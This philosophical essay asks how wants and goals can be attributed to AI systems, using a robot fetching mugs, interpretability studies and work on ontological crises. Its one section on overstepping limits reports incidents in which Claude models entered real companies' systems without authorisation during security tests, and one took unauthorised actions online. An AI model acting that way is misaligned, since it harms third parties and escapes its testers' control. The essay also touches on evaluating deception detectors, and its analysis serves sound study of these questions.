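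An agent that never makes mistakes also reveals less, because its behaviour shows only which actions are best. If an agent makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often, an observer can also work out how much better one action is than another. Neither kind of behaviour resolves the ambiguity about the mug if outcomes are always fifty-fifty. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining behaviour from several environments, which is what changing the odds in the kitchen does. They also say that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer to our question. The ambiguity about the mug may therefore be harmless if we ask what the robot should do this morning, but not if we ask which mug it wants.

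### What behaviour reveals about new situations

Even if we know what an agent wants, we may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment, because we don't know how it thinks the world works. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much we can infer from its behaviour. They assume the agent chooses whatever it expects to be most useful, and that its expectations about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where we observed it.

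They give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. It knows how well each works in the current population, where 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Suppose we now consider using it for patients who also take a drug that fixes blood pressure at that level. In the data, treatment 1 succeeds in all the patients who have that level already, who are 40% of the population. Treatment 0 succeeds in half of them, or 20% of the population. But nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at the new level. At worst for treatment 1, the AI expects it to fail in all of them and treatment 0 to succeed. At best, it expects the reverse. The difference Δ between the success rates it expects therefore lies between

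0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

Without any data, Δ could be anything from −1 to 1. The AI's behaviour has narrowed the range, but the range still includes positive and negative values, so we cannot rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove that the first limit is exact by showing that for every value of Δ an observer can't exclude, some model of the world has that value and fits all the data.

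The range narrows if the observer has watched the agent in more environments. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, no record of its past behaviour, however long, rules out any decision. The range also widens if the agent is pursuing something that only resembles the goal we have measured. If at least 90% of successes by our measure are also successes by the agent's own measure, Δ could be as low as −0.64. If we know of no connection between the two measures, Δ could again be as low as −1.

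The uncertainty in this example is the observer's ignorance, not indeterminacy. The calculations assume that the agent has one model of the world, and an observer who could read that model, or watch the agent treat the new patients, would know more. *General agents contain world models* (2025) supports part of this assumption. It proves that an agent that can fully observe its environment and is good at a wide enough range of tasks must encode a model of that environment in how it chooses actions. But the proof does not show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. Recovering the robot's model of the kitchen would also not settle which mug it was trying to bring.

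### This cheese or any cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and one of their main reasons is that more details can always be added to a goal. They ask whether a mouse wants this cheese or any cheese, whether it would still go for the cheese if it could eat it only later, and whether legally owning the cheese would satisfy it.

Their argument is sound if it means that no measurement could specify a goal completely. But that does not rule out an objective answer about a particular detail. A chemist cannot test a powder in every liquid, but can find out whether it dissolves in water. Similarly, if two researchers each move the cheese and put an identical piece in its place, they should agree on whether the mouse follows the original piece.

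Adding a detail to a goal may make no difference to what a system would do in any possible situation. If the system's history would also be the same either way, there may be no fact about whether its goal includes that detail, but the detail could not affect what anyone can expect from the system. If the detail would make a difference only in situations we cannot arrange, we may never learn whether the goal includes it, but that is no reason to say that the goal depends on who is interpreting the system.

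Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger case about a single score for how goal-directed a system is. They replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, so nothing the mouse does distinguishes seeking the hole from wandering about. But once we have chosen which goals and situations to compare, the result no longer depends on the researcher, and we have already made that choice when we ask whether the robot follows A or the mug on the left.

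They also raise a problem for anyone who hopes to find the goal by examining a system's internal states. A mouse might learn to look for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. Its goal would then depend partly on its surroundings, which no probe of its internal states could show. This externalist point is a reason not to rely on probes alone. The goal can still be objective, since the presence of cheese in the maze is as much a fact as the pattern of activity in the mouse's brain.

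For further evidence, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they suggest that networks do not encode goals directly. A simpler explanation is that the classifier had to identify the task from the raw list of weights. In networks with hidden neurons, reordering the neurons doesn't change what the network does, so two networks that do the same thing may have very different lists. Testing each network on examples from both tasks would presumably have been a much easier way to tell which one it had learned.

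### Whether internal evidence has a unique reading

Some of the best-known evidence about what models represent comes from sparse autoencoders. Researchers used one to find the unit for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations *h* from a long list of patterns, called features, while using only a few at a time:

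h ≈ z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … (with most of the z's equal to 0)

Two autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn different features, which is evidence against there being only one correct list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random numbers from which training starts, and counted a feature as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other autoencoder. Only 30% of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, with a list of about 131,000 features, and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had appeared in no other. Many of the unshared features still had a clear interpretation. An older type of autoencoder learned more consistent features across runs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations,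 not a complete list of what the model uses.

An engineer who found a feature for mug A in one run might therefore fail to find it in the next. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that this disagreement between runs is less serious than it looks. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small, old language model. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs, by a somewhat looser standard than Paulo and Belrose's. Features that came back in nearly every run carried most of the information the model needed to predict the next word. Those that almost never came back tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing these unstable features had little effect, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as they did stable ones.

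The unstable features also lay in much the same region of activation space in every run. Some of the disagreement between autoencoders therefore appears to be harmless, since they may be using different directions to describe the same region. It is less clear that this would help with mug A, because a feature for one mug in one kitchen would be rare, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement with longer lists of features, so the result for GPT-2 may be more reassuring than one for a large model would be.

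Another method, based on causal abstraction, starts with an algorithm that the network might be following and looks for it inside the network. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if we can map the network's states onto the algorithm's steps so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding step. This is a more systematic form of patching. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. They assume that the possible inputs can be counted, that no layer loses information about the input, that each layer can produce every output, and that the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

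They also trained such maps on language models. One task was to complete sentences like "Kristi gave it to" after a text about Juana and Kristi, where the right answer is Juana. With complicated maps, the algorithm perfectly fitted even models with random weights, which had learned nothing. With maps that only rotate the activations, the fit was close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. Much of the structure that researchers claim to find with complicated maps apparently comes from the maps themselves.

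Even a tiny network can have several good explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two layers of three hidden neurons to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another checks whether only the first is on, then whether only the second is, and accepts either. The researchers searched the network exhaustively and found perfect matches for both algorithms, each in several places.

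Allowing only simple maps does not remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an extra neuron that registers whether a noun is masculine or feminine but has no effect on anything. A simple map can combine this neuron with a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Patching along the combined direction then makes it look as if the model chooses "is" or "are" by gender. The paper also reports similar false features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Suppose a robot's network registers which mug is A but never uses this information. A map that combined this unused information with the signal for reaching left or right would make the robot appear to be guided by A.

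Thomas Icard and his co-authors answer the 2025 proof in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They accept that the network implements all those algorithms in a minimal sense. But they point out that people want an explanation to predict what the system will do in untried cases. If a child can judge whether two pairs of pictures are alike in the same way, and we explain this by an algorithm that compares pairs, we expect the child to manage with pairs of arrows too. A map contrived to fit past cases is unlikely to predict new ones. They consider restricting the maps to natural ones, much as Lewis restricted interpretations, but place more weight on prediction and on how the system learns.

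The proof shows only that a fitting map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe the maps it constructs as an extreme form of overfitting, with no guarantee that they work on new inputs. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether we need a unique explanation if several give equally good predictions and control. We would need to choose between explanations of the robot if it follows A according to one and whatever is on the left according to another, but not if it follows A according to all of them.

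### What swapping the mugs can settle

Shuffling the mugs in front of the camera shows whether the robot is following A or following the mug on the left, even if a complicated enough map can fit both descriptions to the same network. So there was already an answer, and we just didn't know it. The test can't distinguish the normal interpretation of the robot's codes from the permuted one, or R₁ from R₂, but neither choice affects which mug reaches Ann.

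A secret exchange is harder to interpret, since a robot that carries off B may have made a mistake or may have wanted whichever mug was there. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give a similar example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. Seeing whether it gives up when the owner is obviously sceptical would help to decide which explanation is right. Smith et al. recommend testing language models in the same way, by changing the situation slightly and seeing how the model's actions change.

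We could play the robot a recording of the exchange. If it put B back and fetched A, this would be evidence that bringing B had been a mistake. But the recording might have given it a new goal instead of revealing the old one. Smith and colleagues report a comparable difficulty with language models, whose apparent beliefs can change with the prompt. As a control, we could also play the recording to robots that Ann had asked for any mug. These should keep B if the recording only reveals the goal a robot already had.

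Many robots could not use a recording. Such a robot would carry B to the table and have the same codes on either interpretation. Only its history and the function of its parts could then settle whether it had made a mistake. Theories of reference differ on how to weigh these, and further swaps would not show which theory is right.

Even a correct theory might not always settle which object a robot wants. If Evans was right about dominant sources, a file whose information comes equally from mugs A and B is about neither mug. We could know everything about the file and the kitchen and still have no reason to say that the robot wants A rather than B.

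## How the truth of a report depends on the words chosen to describe the object

Columbus never heard of Fidel Castro, but "Columbus believed that Castro's island was India" can still be true. Rapaport, Shapiro and Wiebe (1997), in *Quasi-Indexicals and Knowledge Reports*, point out that it is a good answer if someone asks which land Columbus took for India and the speaker has forgotten the name "Cuba". It would mislead someone who asked what Columbus thought when he sighted land, even though his state of mind is the same in both cases. Similarly, "the robot wants mug A" may be true as an answer to one question and false as an answer to another, without any change in the robot.

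### Suitable ways of picking out an object

Kaplan required a vivid name to connect a thinker with an object, so that Ralph's inference about the shortest spy would not count as a belief about a particular person. Aloni's *Individual Concepts in Modal Predicate Logic* discusses cases suggesting that no such requirement will work, because the same description can be good enough for one report and not for another.

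One of these cases comes from Andrea Bonomi. Swann has worked out that his wife Odette has a lover. He plans to kill the man but doesn't know who he is. The lover is Forcheville, the chief of the army. Swann confides in his friend Theo, who is on Forcheville's security staff. Theo tells his colleagues, "Swann wants to kill the chief of the army." They put Swann under surveillance and prevent the murder. Theo's report seems true, although Swann can think of Forcheville only as "Odette's lover", which doesn't seem to be a vivid name. We could relax the vivid-name requirement so that this description counts. But then "Swann believes of the chief of the army that he is Odette's lover" would also be true, and it seems false.

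Aloni concludes that the conversation helps to determine which ways of picking out an object are suitable. Applied to wanting, the view is roughly that "A is such that *s* wants to bring it", said in context C, is true if and only if

∃α [α is suitable in C ∧ α picks out A ∧ *s* wants to bring α]

Kaplan's condition on α depends on the thinker and the object. This condition can also depend on what the speakers are trying to find out, so if two people make the same report about the same robot, one may be right and the other wrong.

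### Notions that nobody mentions

Crimmins and Perry (1989), in *The Prince and the Phone Booth*, give a different account of what the context supplies. In Mark Twain's *The Prince and the Pauper*, Miles Hendon rescues a boy in rags from a mob without realising that he is Prince Edward. To explain why Miles does not bow, a reader might say of the boy that Miles did not believe he was of royal blood, and then add that Miles of course believed that Edward Tudor was of royal blood. Crimmins and Perry think that both reports are true. Miles has two "notions" of Edward, one formed years ago and one formed when he saw the mob. A notion is a particular thing in someone's mind that ties together beliefs and desires about one object. Each report is about one of Miles's notions, but no word in it refers to a notion, so notions are unarticulated constituents of these reports, like the place in "it is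 raining".

Their formula for belief can be adapted to the robot's goals. If the speaker has a particular notion *n* in mind, "the robot wants to bring mug A" means

∃g [g is a goal of the robot ∧ g has the content that the robot brings A ∧ *n* is the part of g that stands for A]

Sometimes a speaker cannot single out a notion and can only say what sort of notion it is. The report then says that there is some notion that meets a condition K:

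∃g ∃n [g is a goal of the robot ∧ g has the content that the robot brings A ∧ *n* is the part of g that stands for A ∧ K(n)]

This version suits Ann's robot. Someone who watches the arm and says "it wants mug A" probably knows nothing about the program, but may be talking about whatever code is steering the arm. That code is "the object ahead and left" at one moment and "what is in the gripper" at another. For the report to be true, the code must still stand for A. Crimmins and Perry hold that what a representation stands for depends partly on its history. Miles's newer notion, for example, is about Edward because Miles formed it when Edward was in front of him. They also allow for mental representations whose content changes with the circumstances, such as each person's idea of "the one I am talking to". The code "ahead and left" seems to be one of these.

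The speaker's words help to determine which notion a report is about, even words outside the description of the object. In an example from Mark Richard, a man is on the phone to a woman. Through his window he sees a woman in a phone booth with a steamroller heading for her, and does not realise that she is the woman he is talking to. He waves at her but gives no warning over the phone. According to Crimmins and Perry, if he said "I believe you are in danger", he would be saying something false, because "I" and "you" direct attention to the notion connected with the phone call. But suppose the woman, who has seen someone waving, says that the man watching her believes she is in danger. If he agrees that "the man watching you believes you are in danger", he says something true, because those words direct attention to the notion he got by looking out of the window. The two sentences differ only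 in how he refers to himself.

### Sorting the mugs by location and by owner

Aloni's contexts supply a set of ways to identify objects. Kobayashi and Flor, in *Quantification Uncovered*, illustrate the idea with a game played with two cards, the ace of spades and the ace of hearts. A player who picks the ace of spades wins ten dollars. The player knows which card is the winning card if we identify the cards by name, but not if we identify them as the card on the left and the card on the right.

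Each of these ways of identifying the cards is what Aloni calls a conceptual cover. It consists of individual concepts, which are rules that pick out one object in each possible situation, as "the card on the left" does. In every situation *w*, exactly one concept in the cover must pick out each object *d*:

∀w ∀d ∃!c [c is in the cover ∧ c(w) = d]

With *n* as the cover that the context supplies, "the robot wants to bring mug A" then has the form

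∃xₙ [xₙ = A ∧ □(the robot brings xₙ)]

Aloni writes about belief, for which □ means "in every situation compatible with what the subject believes". For a want, □ can mean "in every outcome that would fulfil the want". This is a simplification, because every such outcome includes gravity and the definition therefore wrongly implies that the robot wants gravity, but it is adequate for the example of the mugs.

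Suppose the robot's code is currently "the object ahead and left", and B is ahead and to the right. The robot has no information about who owns which mug, so bringing the mug on the left would fulfill its want whether or not that mug was Ann's.

| | Actual kitchen | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on the left | A | A | A |
| Mug on the right | B | B | B |
| Ann's mug | A | A | B |
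| The other mug | B | B | A |
| Mug that the robot brings | | A | A |

If we sort the mugs by location, the concept that picks out A in the actual kitchen is "the mug on the left". The robot brings the mug on the left in both outcomes, so "the robot wants to bring mug A" is true. If we sort them by owner, the concept is "Ann's mug", and the report is false because the robot's want is fulfilled in outcome 2 even though it leaves Ann's mug on the counter. It is also false under this sorting that the robot wants to bring B.

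A visitor who asks why the arm is moving left is probably identifying the mugs by location. If Ann asks whether the robot would have chosen her mug had someone rearranged the counter beforehand, she may be identifying them by owner. Neither can mix the two methods. "The mug on the left" and "Ann's mug" do not form a cover, because in the actual kitchen both pick out A and neither picks out B.

Crimmins and Perry would probably agree that the report is false when Ann is asking about ownership, since the robot has no notion connected with owners. But their notions are inside the robot, and Aloni's concepts need not be, so "Ann's mug" can belong to the cover although the robot has no such code. This makes Aloni's theory easier to apply to a machine whose workings we do not know, but the theory also explains less about what connects the machine with the mug. If we sort the mugs by their distance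 from the sink at noon, it can be true on Aloni's theory that a robot still in its cupboard wants to bring A. Crimmins and Perry require the robot to have a notion of A, and Miles's example suggests that it would normally need some contact with A to have one.

### The speaker's description of no particular object

A report can use the speaker's own description of what someone wants, even when that person wants no particular object. The linguist Janet Fodor pointed this out in 1970, and *On Reporting Attitudes* gives a similar example: "Adrian wants to buy a jacket like Malte's." Adrian may have chosen a particular jacket in a shop without knowing that Malte has one like it. Or he may want to match Malte, so that the likeness is part of what he wants. But he may also want any green jacket of a certain make, with no idea that Malte owns one. The sentence still seems true in this last case,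 though "like Malte's" is the speaker's description and Adrian wants no particular jacket.

Suppose that Ann asks her robot for any mug from the top shelf. All the mugs there belonged to her grandmother, which the robot does not know. Someone might then say, "The robot wants to bring one of her grandmother's mugs." Kamath and Bradford, in *Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?*, write out the usual two readings of such sentences by marking the situation in which each word applies. In the same style, with *w₀* for the actual situation, *w* for any outcome that would fulfil the want, and G for "belonged to Ann's grandmother", the three readings are:

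De re: ∃x [G(x, w₀) ∧ ∀w (the robot brings x in w)]

De dicto: ∀w ∃x [G(x, w) ∧ the robot brings x in w]

Fodor's: ∀w ∃x [G(x, w₀) ∧ the robot brings x in w]

The de re reading is false because it requires one particular mug that the robot brings in every outcome that fulfils its want, and any mug from the shelf will do. The de dicto reading is also false, because the robot would be just as successful if the mugs had come from a shop. Fodor's reading is true because every mug that would fulfil the want in fact belonged to her grandmother.

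Someone may describe what a machine wants in words that the machine could not use. Showing that the description is the speaker's does not establish that the machine wants a particular object that fits it, because the machine may instead want any object of a kind that the speaker describes in this way.

### Comparing the machine with the speaker

Stich explained belief reports without giving "believes" separate de re and de dicto senses. According to *A Content Theory of Belief*, someone who says "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury" performs a skit. The speaker utters "lead floats on mercury" without asserting it, and says that Andrea is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead the speaker to assert it. If we extend this account to wanting, someone who says "the robot wants mug A" is saying that the robot is in a state similar to the one the speaker would express by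 saying "I want mug A".

Two states can be similar in their causes and effects, in the beliefs that surround them, or in what they refer to, and which similarity matters most depends on the conversation. So saying that Fido believes a bone is buried in the yard is natural if we only want to explain his digging, but less natural if we are discussing how little he knows about bones. Likewise, the robot reaches for A and follows it much as a person who wanted A would, but it knows almost nothing about mugs. A visitor who wants to understand the arm's movements can ignore this difference, but it may matter to someone who asks whether the robot understands what Ann's mug means to her.

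Similar beliefs can also outweigh the history of a name. In one of Stich's cases, a dying man tells Edgar, an FBI agent, that "Boris Nogoodnik did it", meaning a KGB officer he recognised. But the officer has planted clues that point to another man called Boris Nogoodnik, and from these Edgar forms beliefs about the killer's address, car and cigarettes. Most people would say that Edgar believes the second man did it, although he got the name from someone who was talking about the first. Similarly, if the robot learned "Lisbon" from Ann as a name for A, but all its stored information under that name describes B, we might say that it wants B.

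Stich considers the objection that similarity is too vague for belief reports, which can be very precise. He replies that context can make a claim of similarity precise. A visitor to a gallery may call two portraits very similar even if only one of the sitters wears earrings. An expert comparing a Rembrandt with a forgery would not call them very similar if the forger had left out the earrings. This is a good reply, but Stich's theory still needs an account of reference. Two robots may behave similarly towards different mugs, and then only what their states refer to makes one of them similar to a person who wants mug A.

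### Whether context does all the work

If speakers can make a report true by sorting the mugs differently, it may seem that the theory would let them say whatever they liked. Aloni's two conditions, that a cover must include every object and count none of them twice, do not rule out much. The number of covers for a set D of objects and a set W of situations is

(|D|!)^(|W| − 1)

For two mugs and the three situations in the table, this gives (2!)² = 4 covers. Two sort the mugs by location and by owner. The other two are artificial. In one, the concept that picks out A in the actual kitchen picks out B in outcome 1 and A in outcome 2. "The robot wants to bring mug A" is true if we sort the mugs by location and false on the other three covers, so something besides the two conditions has to select the right cover.

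Aloni answers that speakers avoid changing from one cover to another without a reason and try to say things that are true and informative. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, Susan tells her mother, a successful artist, that the college registrar has advised her to ask for a larger allowance from home. "He must think I am rich!" says her mother. This is acceptable if we identify her as Susan's mother, though the registrar has no idea who she is. "He must think I am your mother" is not acceptable, because it would be uninformative if we identified her in the same way. For the same reason, we would not normally sort the mugs into the one that the robot will bring and the one that it will leave, because "The robot wants to bring mug A" would then be true of almost any robot that was going to bring A.

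These rules do not explain every case. Suppose Ortcutt is the shortest spy, and Ralph would agree that the shortest spy is fat but not that Ortcutt is fat. Aloni observes that people reject "Ralph believes that Ortcutt is fat", even though identifying Ortcutt as the shortest spy would make the sentence true and informative. Perhaps the difference is that Susan and her mother were already talking about Susan's family, whereas nobody was talking about the heights of spies. A theory that relies on such differences can explain many of our judgements after we make them, but it may not be able to predict them all.

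The objection is weaker if it means that the speaker decides what the robot wants. Crimmins and Perry compare belief reports to reports of velocity, which make sense only if something counts as stationary. A passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track. We can choose which to talk about, but our choice changes neither speed. Likewise, we can choose to sort the mugs by location, but this does not make an arm follow mug A if its program searches each new image for any mug in roughly the right place.

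Aloni's theory makes it harder to say that the robot wants mug A itself, because a report that is de re in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's metaphysical sense cannot depend on how we pick out the object. Mug A can have the property of being wanted by the robot when we sort the mugs by location, and it has that property whatever we call it, but it does not have the plain property of being wanted by the robot.

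### Models that entered real companies' systems

In 2026, people had a practical reason to ask whether an AI system had wanted to do something to a particular company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company disclosed a fourth incident in September, and a search of 481 million transcripts found no others. Anthropic's September assessment explained that the instructions given to the models described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The models also ran without the released versions' cyber safeguards, as is standard for such tests.

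Suppose somebody says of one of these models, "It wanted to break into that company." If this means that the model wanted to break into a real company as such, the report is de dicto and probably false. A simulated company would have served the model's purpose just as well, and according to its instructions, the company was simulated. Even if the model had noticed and ignored signs that the company was real, that would not mean it wanted the company to be real.

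The de re report has a better chance of being true. The model was dealing with a particular system, and that system belonged to the company, whatever the model took it to be. Donnellan's speaker at the party was likewise thinking of the person he could see, even though that person was not drinking a martini. We can say that the company's system is such that the model wanted to get into it if we identify systems by which one the model was acting on, but not if we sort them into real and simulated ones.

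Two parts of the original sentence go beyond this. The first is the mention of the company, since the model may have represented the system without representing the company that owned it. Similarly, someone may turn a dial on a control panel he believes is a dummy and cool a real greenhouse because of a wiring mistake. He wanted to turn the dial, but it does not follow that he wanted to do anything to the greenhouse. The second is "break into", which suggests entry without permission. As Stich objected to Armstrong, a de re reading lets the speaker choose how to describe the object, but not how to describe what the subject wants to do with it. A model that believed it was doing an authorised exercise may have wanted to enter the system without wanting to break into it.

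Even the more careful de re report could be false. If the model would have gone to any other system that seemed equally useful for its task, it may have wanted no system in particular. In that case, it would not be true even on Fodor's reading that the model wanted to enter some real company's system, because a simulated system would also have fulfilled the want. The report would then be true on none of the three readings, and it would be better to say that the model wanted to complete its task and entered the company's system while trying to do so.

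Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Testers could find out how much a model's beliefs about its target matter by replaying an incident like this one and telling the model that the target is a real, unrelated person.

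If the model attacked just as often as before, it would be less plausible that it attacked only when it believed its target was unreal. But the model might not believe the testers, since telling it that a target is real could be part of a test. The result also wouldn't show that the model wanted to harm a real person. If the target is real, every outcome that fulfils the want may include harm to a real person, but every such outcome also includes gravity, which the model need not want. The model might likewise ignore the harm rather than aim at it.

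### Predicting, explaining and blaming

The best report of the incidents also depends on the speaker's purpose. Someone warning the company during an attack can reasonably say, "It wants to get into your system." Theo's report about Swann was similarly useful because his colleagues had to know whom to protect and did not need to know how Swann thought of that person. An engineer predicting what the model will do in the next test should not name the company, since this would suggest that the model would look for the same company again. If the model would accept any useful system, "It wants whatever access the task seems to require" is a better prediction.

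An explanation of what the model did should mention the representation that guided its actions. Aloni makes a similar point about Ralph, who mistakes the woman on his left, Ann, for Bea, and thinks that Bea is insane. If he suddenly chases Ann to take her to an institution, we can explain this by saying that he believes Ann is insane, but that would be a strange answer if someone asked what he thinks of Ann in general. "It wanted to get into that company's system" can explain why the model kept acting on one system and not another, but we can't infer from it whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the system was real.

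When we blame someone, we usually care what they knew or should have known about the object. Whether Swann knew that his victim was the chief of the army would hardly matter if he were on trial for planning a murder, but it would matter a great deal if he were on trial for plotting against the army. "It wanted to break into that company" sounds more like the charge of plotting against the army, because it suggests that the model knew it was dealing with a real company and meant to enter its system without permission. We can criticise a model for recklessness without claiming that it wanted to break into any particular company, and the people who set up the tests may also be to blame for the mistake that connected the models to the internet.

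## Whether a want survives a change of representation, and what would satisfy it

A software update changes the robot itself, unlike a change in the words used for the mug. Suppose Ann's robot is carrying mug A when it installs a new vision program. The old program divided the scene into mugs, spoons and plates. The new one represents thousands of small patches of surface, and records where each one is and which ones move together. The update converts the robot's goal from "the tracked mug is on the table" to "the patches that the gripper is now carrying are on the table". Nothing in the robot represents a mug any more, so it may seem that the robot can no longer want one.

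### The same want before and after

A reasonable test is whether the same outcomes would fulfil the robot's goal before and after the update. If they would, the robot still wants the same thing, even if it now represents that thing differently.

| Outcome | Old goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| A arrives whole | fulfilled | fulfilled |
| B arrives instead | not fulfilled | not fulfilled |
| A arrives in pieces | not fulfilled | fulfilled |
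| A arrives with a new handle | unclear | not fulfilled |

The two goals match in everything that is likely to happen on an ordinary morning. They differ over the broken mug, but the engineers could correct that by requiring the patches to keep their arrangement. The old program may never have determined whether a mug with a new handle is the same mug, so the new goal can determine this without contradicting it. A want survives well enough if the new goal matches the old one wherever the old one gave a definite result, even if they differ elsewhere.

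For a want to survive, the new state must have the same satisfaction condition as the old one and must also come from it in the right way. If the update erased the goal and Ann then repeated her request, the robot would have a new want, even though its satisfaction condition would be the same.

The test also needs something else, such as a theory of reference, to determine what would satisfy the want. During the original errand, if the code "the object nearest the sink" alone determined this, B would become the right mug as soon as the arm lifted A. The robot has a series of wants if each code sets its own satisfaction condition, but one want throughout if the tracker sets it, much as Evans thought that a thought can persist while its expression changes.

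Copying a want word for word can change what would satisfy it. A forum exchange under *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto* uses the example of a person, human24, who wants a cookie. An AI that copied the want as "I get a cookie" would want a cookie for itself. An AI that worked out the want by watching human24 would more probably arrive at "human24 gets a cookie", which would be satisfied by the same outcomes as human24's own want. Similarly, if engineers copied the want "what is in my gripper is on the table" to a robot in another kitchen, a different object would have to end up on the table.

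### De Blanc's ontological crises

An agent's ontology, as AI researchers use the word, is its model of what the world contains and how it behaves. An agent faces an "ontological crisis", according to de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, when it replaces the model in which its goal was defined. His method for translating the goal works like this:

1. The old model has a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a table T₀ˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, Q₀, gives the probability of each observation in each state.
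2. A utility function U gives a number to every state of the old model, and the agent tries to make this number large.
3. The agent adopts a new model with different states and its own tables, T₁ˣ and Q₁. The possible actions and observations stay the same.
4. A map φ sends each new state *s* to a set of probabilities over the old states *r*. The new utility of *s* is the average utility of its old counterparts:

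U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U(r)

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map, ψ, from the old states to the new ones, and looks for the pair that lets each model stand in for the other as well as possible. For example, the agent should be able to predict an action's result in the new model by translating its present state into the old model, applying the old table and translating the result back. The full set of requirements is

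T₁ˣ ≈ ψT₀ˣφ and Q₁ ≈ Q₀φ

T₀ˣ ≈ φT₁ˣψ and Q₀ ≈ Q₁ψ

A program searches for the maps with the smallest total mismatch. It calculates mismatch as Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle place almost equally between the old second and third. The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, so the agent still goes to the right end.

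That goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would give the five places utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. Standing in the middle would be worth about half as much as standing in the second place, although nothing in the old goal suggests that it can be partly satisfied.

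The translation can also depend on where the method's search begins, because the search found several local optima (maps that no small change would improve). The search returns its best map even if no good one exists. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it takes too much computation for large models.

For Ann's robot, a more serious problem comes from de Blanc's requirement that only the structure of the models should matter, and not the labels on their states. Let π be the exchange of A and B throughout the old model. If the mugs look and behave alike, this exchange leaves all the model's probabilities as they were, so that

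(ψπ⁻¹)T₀ˣ(πφ) = ψT₀ˣφ

The maps also meet the other requirements equally well, so for every map on which the patches in the gripper belong to A, there is an equally good one on which they belong to B. One translation makes the robot put down the mug it is holding, and the other makes it continue to the table.

We could break the tie by also requiring the new model's current state to correspond to the old model's. If the old program had A in the gripper when the update began, the patches in the gripper at that moment belong to A. But if the robot had already put both mugs down and lost track of them, the old model would give equal probability to both arrangements and the tie would remain. An update can therefore preserve the result of tracking, but we can't identify A by comparing the two models if the robot has already lost track of it.

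De Blanc considers avoiding the problem by defining goals in terms of observations, which do not change when the model does. He rejects this because we care about the world, and observations are only a proxy for it. For example, the robot's camera image of a mug on the table has the same meaning in the old program and the new one, but mug B would produce that image too.

### Diamonds and ghosts

The difficulty can also arise with goals that seem simple and precise. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) poses the problem of specifying an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it had vast computing power. Diamond seems easy to define. *Ontology identification*, which works through the problem, measures it by counting the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

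Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their agent's model treats a carbon atom as a basic object of type 6, and the agent measures diamond by counting the type-6 objects bound to four others. Atoms then turn out to have smaller parts. We would expect a sensible agent to decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and to go on making diamonds. But an agent that can consider only worlds made of basic atoms cannot do this. Its best explanation of experiments in nuclear physics may be that it lives in a world of basic atoms, where a giant computer simulates nuclear physics and controls its camera. It would then try to make diamonds in that imagined outer world, and its behavior in ours would be hard to predict.

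Even an agent that could revise its model would have to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since it has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. The old definition did not settle this because it did not mention neutrons. *Ontology identification* suggests that the agent should ask its programmers about such cases, but adds that it might have the same trouble identifying its programmers. If its instructions describe them as things made of carbon atoms, it has to identify carbon atoms before it can find the programmers.

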